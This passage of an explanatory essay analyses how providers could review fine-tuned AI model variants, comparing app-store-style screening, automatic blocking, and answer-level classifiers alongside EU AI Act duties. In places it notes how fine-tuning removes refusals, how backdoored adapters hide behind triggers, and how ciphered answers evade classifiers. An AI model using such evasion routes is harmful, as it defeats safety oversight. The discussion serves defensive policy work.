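Pressure from its card processor changed Civitai's rules faster than anything else had. Civitai had tolerated models of real people for over two years, then tightened its rules twice in two months. 404 Media reported that the processor still stopped handling its card payments in May 2025, after Civitai declined to remove all mature material. Some of what Civitai banned in April was lawful fiction. Nobody had to show that a particular model caused harm, and uploaders could not appeal to the card company. The processor also had no influence over archives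 that didn't take cards, where many of the banned models ended up.

### Deterring the people who submit

Review also works through the submissions that never arrive. Suppose a fraudulent app would earn its developer G if it got through, review catches it with probability c, and a developer who is caught loses L. Submitting it is a bad bet when

cL > (1 − c)G.

If a bad app that passes review earns its developer $50,000, and review catches 80% of such apps, the expected gain is $10,000, and any developer who stands to lose more than $12,500 if caught should stay honest. Someone with a new account risks little more than the $99 membership fee, while a developer who makes $100,000 a year from other apps risks much more. Even with the same error rate, reviewers therefore face far fewer bad submissions from people with an identity and an income to lose.

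Apple's system relies on this. Developers have to register and sign their code with a certificate, so Apple can trace malware to an account and close it. Fraudsters respond by opening new accounts, which keeps L low. This is why Google works to verify developers' identities.

The threat of removal doesn't deter every developer. Epic had a well-known name and a very profitable game, and in 2020 it openly broke its contract with Apple by switching on its own payment system in *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game. But many iPhone players also played on consoles or computers, and Apple's expert calculated that Epic kept 81% to 88% of its revenue from iPhone players, though Epic's expert read the same data differently. Epic also wanted to provoke a lawsuit. A small developer whose customers are all on iPhones couldn't have taken that risk.

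Deterrence carries over reasonably well to businesses that fine-tune a model through a provider's service, because a hospital or bank, for example, has a contract, a reputation and a product that depends on continued access. Deterrence works poorly on public hubs, where an uploader can be anonymous and may have no income to lose.

With personal adapters, there is often nobody to deter. A user who chats about programming has not decided to weaken the model's refusals and may not know that it has happened, so the formula, which describes a choice, does not apply. Banning the user would punish an innocent person without making the fault less common in other people's adapters. The provider decides how to train the adapters and what safety examples to mix in, so a penalty can reduce accidental refusal loss only if it falls on the provider.

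### The provider as author and reviewer

Apple reviews apps that other people made. The provider of personal adapters reviews its own work, and this changes its incentives in several ways.

The company chooses the test, the judge model and the refusal limit. In Seth and colleagues' results, raising the limit from 20 points to 50 would cut the failures from ten to one without improving any adapter. Apple can loosen its guidelines too, but it publishes them, and thousands of developers read every change. Outsiders can't see a company's internal refusal limit unless the company publishes it.

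When the provider finds a failure, it also has to retrain the adapter or serve a duller model to a paying customer. The people responsible for the personalisation feature will argue, perhaps sometimes correctly, that the test was too strict. A provider could usefully adopt Apple's promise to keep app review separate from its own app teams, but PPC Land's objection that the reviewers and app teams still work for the same company would also apply.

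Users won't put enough pressure on the provider to fix unsafe adapters, because some of them prefer those adapters. A person whose adapter has stopped refusing harmful requests may find it more helpful, use it more and rate it highly. If the provider judges its adapters by ratings or renewals, it could unintentionally favour unsafe ones. The people harmed, such as victims of well-written fraudulent emails, are usually not customers, so they can't put pressure on the provider by cancelling a subscription.

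| Reviewer | Who bears most of a wrongful block | Who bears most of a missed item | What makes errors costly to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The developer | Customers | Its reputation for security; regulators; developers' complaints |
| Social platform | The person who posted | Viewers and the people a post attacks | Fines, advertisers and politicians |
| Model hub | The uploader | People the model's output depicts or deceives | Payment companies; few legal duties |
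| Provider of personal adapters | The user, who may not notice | Third parties, and sometimes the user | Publicity and lawsuits, if anyone traces the harm |

The provider's most profitable policy depends heavily on how often harm is traced back to it. Suppose one wrongly blocked user in a hundred cancels a $200 subscription, so B is $2. If one missed adapter in 10,000 leads to a scandal or lawsuit that costs $1 million, M is $100 and the threshold is about 2%. That is the base rate in the example fleet, so the provider would gain almost nothing by switching on an untested adapter. If victims can trace the harm only once per million missed adapters, M is $1 and the threshold rises to 67%. The screen's flags are right 65% of the time, so the provider would save money by ignoring them. These amounts are invented, but they show that the same provider could sensibly be very strict or do almost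 nothing.

### What favours good review

A provider's exposure to blame and liability makes the stricter case more likely. Every reply carries the provider's name, so if a journalist gets one adapter to explain how to make a nerve agent, the story will be about the company. A hub or Facebook can blame the user who uploaded or posted something, but a provider that trained the adapter, tested it and ran it on its own servers has nobody else to blame. Section 230 would probably be little help either, since it protects companies from liability for information that someone else provided.

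A provider that controls the server also loses less by reviewing well, because it can block an adapter and fall back on the base model. Apple gives up much more when it rejects a popular game. The provider's records can also show which adapter produced a harmful reply, if an investigator examines them. This makes it harder for a provider to rely on harm being untraceable, although a provider that wants to do so might keep fewer records.

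Apple and Google can also put pressure on chatbot providers, because most chatbots have a phone app that the two companies have to approve. According to the court's order, Apple lets social media apps do their own moderation but removed Parler because it moderated too little. Apple could treat a chatbot with unsafe personal adapters the same way. It would be checking whether the provider's review works, which is a far smaller task than checking a million adapters.

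Competition could make review stricter or looser. People can change chatbots more easily than phones, and some would leave for a service that refuses less. Businesses that buy fine-tuning for their own customers are more likely to want evidence of safety, because the model's errors would embarrass them too.

### Who is legally responsible for a modified model

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the act classifies as carrying "systemic risk", must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties.

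In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

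Training a personal adapter takes far less than this threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. A model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta reported for Llama 3, would therefore take 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter on a million tokens, perhaps a year of one user's conversations, takes at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or one five-millionth of the threshold. Even a million such adapters together would use only a fifteenth of the original compute.

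The provider's obligations depend on whose base model it uses. If the provider trained the base model itself, the Commission treats its later changes, both before and after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider remains responsible for the model and must keep its documentation up to date. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, which would presumably include how a million adapters affect the model's refusals.

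If the company instead trained adapters for somebody else's open model, its changes would fall far below the threshold, so it would have no duties as a model provider, although it might have others as the provider of the chatbot. The maker of the open model would remain the provider of the original, but couldn't test adapters it never sees. Most public variants on hubs are in the same position. The Commission regards the person who uploads a new general-purpose model, not the hub, as its provider, but someone who uploads a small fine-tune of an existing model usually isn't a provider.

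It is less clear who is responsible for customers' fine-tunes. According to the guidelines, who made a modification has to be decided case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through a company's service. The company usually keeps the weights, which suggests that it could be responsible for a change the customer asked for. That would be sensible, since only the company can test the result and switch it off.

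Compute is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new abilities, but a poor guide to whether it has stopped refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the 340 examples that removed GPT-4's safeguards would have taken a negligible amount of compute. The Commission chose its threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. For models with systemic risk, it also says that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This seems to imply that the provider of such a model should foresee the effects of small modifications, and it has been well known since 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing.

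The rule spares small developers, as intended. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will not trigger a provider's duties, and a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

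Ordinary liability law may matter more to someone harmed by an adapter. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The maker can be liable for defects that arise after release, while the software is still under the maker's control. A hosted adapter that the provider retrains every month fits that description closely. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help the person who sent money to a fraudster.

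## A review scheme for one million personal variants, worked through

A provider that retrains a million adapters every month, and may be held responsible for all of them, needs a review routine it can afford to repeat. This section compares three schemes for the example fleet, in which 20,000 adapters are unsafe. In Scheme A, which copies the app store, software screens every adapter, people review every flagged one, and the provider releases the rest. Scheme B uses the same screening but no human reviewers. The provider automatically blocks every flagged adapter and serves the user the base model instead. In Scheme C, the provider approves the training procedure, tests a random sample of the adapters it produces, and checks every answer from every adapter before the user sees it.

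The figures below cover one round, meaning one pass through all million adapters. The error rates are the same assumptions as in earlier sections.

### Scheme A: people review every flag

With an ordinary screen, which catches 90% of unsafe adapters and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones, human review takes 13,900 hours per round. If the reviewers are wrong one time in ten, 3,800 unsafe adapters stay in service and 980 users lose an acceptable one.

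In those hours, reviewers clear 8,820 acceptable adapters that the screen had flagged. That works out to about 1.6 hours of staff time per cleared adapter, including time spent on adapters that were correctly flagged. At $30 an hour, the provider pays $47 to give one user a month of personalisation, more than twice the $20 a subscriber pays each month for the whole service.

Scheme A is most likely to fail because of its workload. Suppose a strict screen catches 98% of unsafe adapters but wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. It produces 117,600 flags, which take 58,800 hours to review. With monthly retraining, this requires about 415 full-time reviewers, compared with 98 for the ordinary screen. A provider with 98 reviewers can't use the strict screen, so its staff budget limits how strict the screen can be. If the flags increase anyway, the reviewers have to spend less time on each, as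 seems to have happened at Apple.

### Scheme B: block every flag

A provider that blocks every flag automatically can use either screen, because extra flags need no extra staff.

| | Ordinary screen, human review | Ordinary screen, automatic block | Strict screen, human review | Strict screen, automatic block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 27,800 | 27,800 | 117,600 | 117,600 |
| Staff hours | 13,900 | 0 | 58,800 | 0 |
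| Unsafe adapters in service | 3,800 | 2,000 | 2,360 | 400 |
| Acceptable adapters blocked | 980 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 98,000 |

Surprisingly, the two middle columns show that reviewing the strict screen's flags by hand blocks exactly as many acceptable adapters as automatic blocking with the ordinary screen, misses more unsafe ones, and takes 58,800 hours. Hand review would miss fewer unsafe adapters than the automatic scheme if reviewers wrongly cleared fewer than about 8% of them.

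App stores can't copy Scheme B because a wrongly blocked developer has no fallback. A strict screen is acceptable for personal adapters because a wrongly blocked user still has a working chatbot, but the strictest screen isn't necessarily the best one.

### Choosing the threshold

Moving from the ordinary screen to the strict one catches another 1,600 unsafe adapters, but it also takes personalisation away from another 88,200 users whose adapters are acceptable, or 55 users for each extra unsafe adapter caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what those unsafe adapters would have done. On the earlier assumptions about users' messages, each would have given a harmful answer about once in 500 days. The strict screen would therefore prevent about 96 harmful answers a month, and for each one prevented, more than 900 users would go without personalisation for that month. The actual benefit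 would be smaller, because the base model would also answer some of those requests.

That is clearly unjustified for preventing a crude insult, but it may be well justified for preventing usable instructions for a nerve agent. The provider should therefore be strict about a few very dangerous subjects and more lenient about the rest. But false alarms add up when many subjects are tested separately. If an adapter has to pass tests in 13 categories, and each test independently fails 1% of acceptable adapters, about 12% of acceptable adapters will fail at least one. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, the provider would have to reduce the rate in each category to about 0.08%.

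The strict screen's mistakes also accumulate over repeated rounds. If they are independent from month to month, a user whose adapter is always acceptable has a 72% chance of losing it at least once in a year. If they aren't independent, some nurses and programmers may never get a working adapter. Most affected users won't notice, so the main way Scheme B fails is that the provider could go on selling a personalisation feature that a large minority of its customers don't have.

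Some flagged adapters might be repairable. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch that requires no further training. The researchers compared a base model's internal activity on different kinds of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and turned the difference into a very small adapter that they could load with any fine-tune of the same base. The eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had lost an average of 4.9 points on safety tests, gained about 8.5 points from the patch, with little change in general ability or needless refusals. The Qwen models also became safer, but they lost more general ability and needlessly refused more requests. The researchers don't claim that the patch withstands a determined attacker, but personal adapters more often lose refusals by accident, and the patch suits that problem well. The provider would have to screen the patched adapters again.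 At 300 prompts each, the 117,600 adapters flagged by the strict screen would require about 35 million replies.

### Scheme C: approve the procedure and check the answers

All million adapters come from one procedure, so a provider can test a sample of them, somewhat as a factory tests light bulbs. It first fixes the base model, adapter size, training length, training-data filter and proportion of safety examples. It then trains a trial batch of 3,000 adapters for randomly chosen users, tests them thoroughly, and trains the rest only if few enough of the batch are unsafe. The trial comes first because rejecting the procedure after release would mean withdrawing all million adapters, which few managers would want to do.

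In the example fleet, a batch of 3,000 should contain about 60 unsafe adapters, from which the provider could estimate that between 1.5% and 2.6% of the fleet is unsafe. Testing the batch removes hardly any unsafe adapters, so nearly 20,000 would go into service. Its benefit is that the provider learns how good the training procedure is and can improve it. If a change to the training reduced the unsafe share from 2% to 0.2%, the fleet would contain 2,000 unsafe adapters, as many as Scheme B with the ordinary screen leaves in service, and the provider would not have to block anyone. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning (2025)* mentions adding safety data and removing problematic data as ways to modify training, but it is not known how much either would help with personal adapters.

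A random batch can also miss a fault that affects few people. If the procedure went wrong for all 10,000 speakers of some language, the batch would include about 30 of them, and the provider would probably see the pattern if it looked. If it went wrong for only 100 users, the batch would most likely include none of them.

The other half of Scheme C is a classifier that checks every answer and blocks the harmful ones. The provider can judge what an adapter has just written, as a platform judges a post, without having to predict everything it might write. The classifier also covers harmful answers caused by the base model itself.

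Suppose the classifier stops 95% of harmful answers and 0.1% of acceptable ones. The 20,000 unsafe adapters would produce about 40 harmful answers a day, of which two would get through. The classifier would also stop about 10,000 acceptable answers a day, so the average user would lose one about every 100 days. It would need to stop 81% of harmful answers to match Scheme A, and 98% to match Scheme B with the strict screen.

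| | Scheme A, ordinary screen | Scheme B, strict screen | Scheme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per round | 13,900 | 0 | about 150 |
| Unsafe adapters in service | 3,800 | 400 | nearly 20,000 |
| Acceptable adapters blocked | 980 | 98,000 | almost none |
| Harmful answers reaching users per day | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable answers stopped per day | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Scheme C's 150 hours include about 45 for checking flags from the trial batch. The rest are for looking into users whose answers set off repeated alarms. The figures for A and B leave out the sampling needed to measure each scheme's errors.

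The row for harmful answers assumes that users with unsafe adapters behave like everyone else, but hostile users won't. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that an attacker's adapter may seem harmless in tests and misbehave only on a trigger that the attacker knows. Schemes A and B would release such an adapter and not monitor it afterwards. A classifier would at least check the dangerous answer when the attacker asks for it, and a user who got ten such answers a day would set off several alarms on the first day.

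Scheme C fails when the classifier can't recognise the harm. Answers in cipher would probably get past it, as they get past tests in plain English. The provider could block every answer it can't read, but programmers often have good reason to ask for encoded text. Harm can also be spread over many answers, each acceptable on its own. And because the scheme depends on one classifier, a day's failure would leave nearly 20,000 unsafe adapters running with nothing to catch their answers. Scheme B would already have taken most of them out of service.

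The best arrangement for this fleet is probably Scheme C with automatic blocking for the few most dangerous subjects. Human reviewers would then spend their time on trial batches, repeated alarms and complaints.

### Which schemes need a host

Schemes B and C work only for hosted variants, because Scheme B needs a provider that can switch the user back to the base model, and Scheme C needs one that trains the adapters and sees every answer. A hub could use Scheme A before it publishes an upload, or block flagged uploads automatically. But a wrongly blocked uploader would get no substitute, and the hub could not recall downloaded copies of a variant it had missed.

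A company that lets people download weights can set terms for their use. Thinking Machines Lab, which offers a fine-tuning platform called Tinker, does this in its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers its models and modified versions of them. Such terms may give the company grounds to act against someone who breaks them, but it would first have to detect the violation.

Business fine-tunes are hosted, so all three schemes are possible. Scheme B suits them badly because the base model may not be able to do the job, as with the hospital's billing codes. Scheme A makes more sense for them than for personal adapters, because a business adapter may have thousands of users, which makes half an hour of a reviewer's time easier to justify.

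### Judging the system or the single case

Under Scheme C, nobody decides whether a particular user's adapter is acceptable. Legal scholars have debated a similar approach to social media. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) objects to the usual picture of moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users appeal to higher reviewers. She argues that online speech is too fast and plentiful for this, and that giving users ever more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre". She argues that regulators should look instead at the decisions a company makes before anybody posts anything.

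Evelyn Douek said on the podcast *The Sunday Show* (2022) that a company making hundreds of thousands of moderation decisions an hour will get many wrong, so it has to choose which mistakes it prefers. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and ended up removing posts by volunteers who were sewing them. A looser rule would have left those posts up but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Her 2021 article, *Governing Online Speech*, had already framed moderation as a choice about which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Before some elections, Facebook has temporarily enforced its rules more strictly and accepted more wrongful removals. Douek wants independent checks on whether that is justified.

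Appeals also give a lopsided picture of a company's mistakes. Douek cites a quarterly report from Facebook's Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions. People whose own posts had been removed appealed 20 times as often as people who wanted somebody else's post removed. She points out that there is no reason to think Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. With personal adapters, the imbalance would be nearly complete, because almost nobody will appeal a decision that lets them keep an unsafe one.

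The law professor Kate Klonick replied in the same journal with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She agrees that moderation is a system and that perfection is impossible, but she denies that scholars overlooked this and accuses Douek of caricaturing their work. Her more important objection is that individual decisions are part of the system, so understanding the system requires studying them too. She fears that presenting the two approaches as alternatives will undo protections for users that took years to win. She also doubts that Douek's own proposals, including annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, would escape the charge of theatre, since companies can perform for auditors as well as for users.

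A simpler argument for individual decisions is that a low average error rate does not help the person affected by an error. The nurse who loses her adapter every month is entitled to ask why, even if the provider's figures are excellent.

Douek's argument is stronger for personal adapters than for posts, because the adapters come from one procedure and correcting one fault can repair thousands of them. Blocking an adapter also doesn't silence anybody, since the user can still talk to the base model, and this weakens the objection that speech deserves special protection. But the provider can still review individual cases, because reviewing only those that users bring takes fairly little time. Suppose it uses Scheme B with the strict screen, tells all 117,600 blocked users, and 5% of them ask for human review. At half an hour each, the 5,880 reviews take 2,940 hours, about a fifth of Scheme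 A's total. If blocked users with acceptable and unsafe adapters are equally likely to ask, and reviewers are wrong one time in ten, the provider restores 4,410 acceptable adapters and mistakenly restores 98 unsafe ones. Each acceptable adapter restored takes about 40 minutes of review instead of 1.6 hours, and it goes to someone who cared enough to ask. The provider also learns from the requests which users its screen treats badly, which supports Klonick's point that individual cases are evidence about the system.

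### What companies do with customised models

The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe for customers' fine-tunes most resemble Scheme B. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests every finished model in 13 categories, such as illicit advice, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If a model fails more examples in a category than that category's preset threshold allows, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. The documentation doesn't give the thresholds, the number of examples or an error rate. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well.

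Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, checks both the training data and the trained model. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans the data first and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if harmful answers exceed an "acceptable rate", which customers can't change. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* also include a version of Scheme C's answer checking, in which filters examine both prompts and answers while a model is in use, though customers can configure them.

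Two complaints show how such automatic blocks go wrong. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes building a classifier that needed violent examples in its training data. Microsoft had allowed Ayala's organisation to change the filters on its deployed models, but a separate check on training data rejected the job. The check may have worked as Microsoft intended and still given a bad result, which a person could have seen in a few minutes.

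In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer describes a model that turned questions about data into analysis plans. After it failed OpenAI's checks, the developer retrained a model on an earlier dataset that had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed too. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests the check was at fault. Microsoft logs only whether a model is deployable, which protects customers' privacy but would make such faults hard to investigate if many occurred at once.

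Other companies promise less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor customers' use by automated or manual review, so it can adopt any of the three schemes or none.

None of this shows that a scheme works for a million variants. Microsoft refers to "hundreds of customers" using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If 500 customers each made ten fine-tunes a year, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 2,500 hours, less than two full-time reviewers work in a year. At that scale, Microsoft could have a person look at every disputed block.

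OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can create jobs only until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

### Questions for a provider

A provider that says it reviews every variant could mean almost anything, from a scan of the file to three days of investigation by specialists. These questions help to establish which:

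1. What did you test? A scan of the training data or a search for malicious code counts as a review but won't reveal refusal loss. The provider should have tested the finished adapter with the same base model, instructions and filters that the user gets.
2. How many prompts did you use for each variant, and on what subjects? If a variant refused all of 30 harmful requests, it may still answer one in ten. The provider should also know whether it tested the languages its users speak.
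3. What share of unsafe variants do you miss, and how did you measure it? One way is to make unsafe adapters deliberately and put them through the normal process without telling the reviewers. By the 3/n rule, a claim to catch at least 98% needs about 150 such adapters with none missed, and they should include accidental failures as well as planted ones.
4. How many acceptable variants did you block last month, and how many of those users had also lost their adapter the month before? A provider that counts only complaints will not know.
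5. What has changed since the test? If the answer includes the base model or the standing instructions, the approval is for a different configuration.
6. Who checked? The best answer is somebody outside the company who chose the sample and the prompts, and who could examine both the blocked variants and the released ones. If it was the team that built the personalisation feature, the provider has in effect marked its own work.
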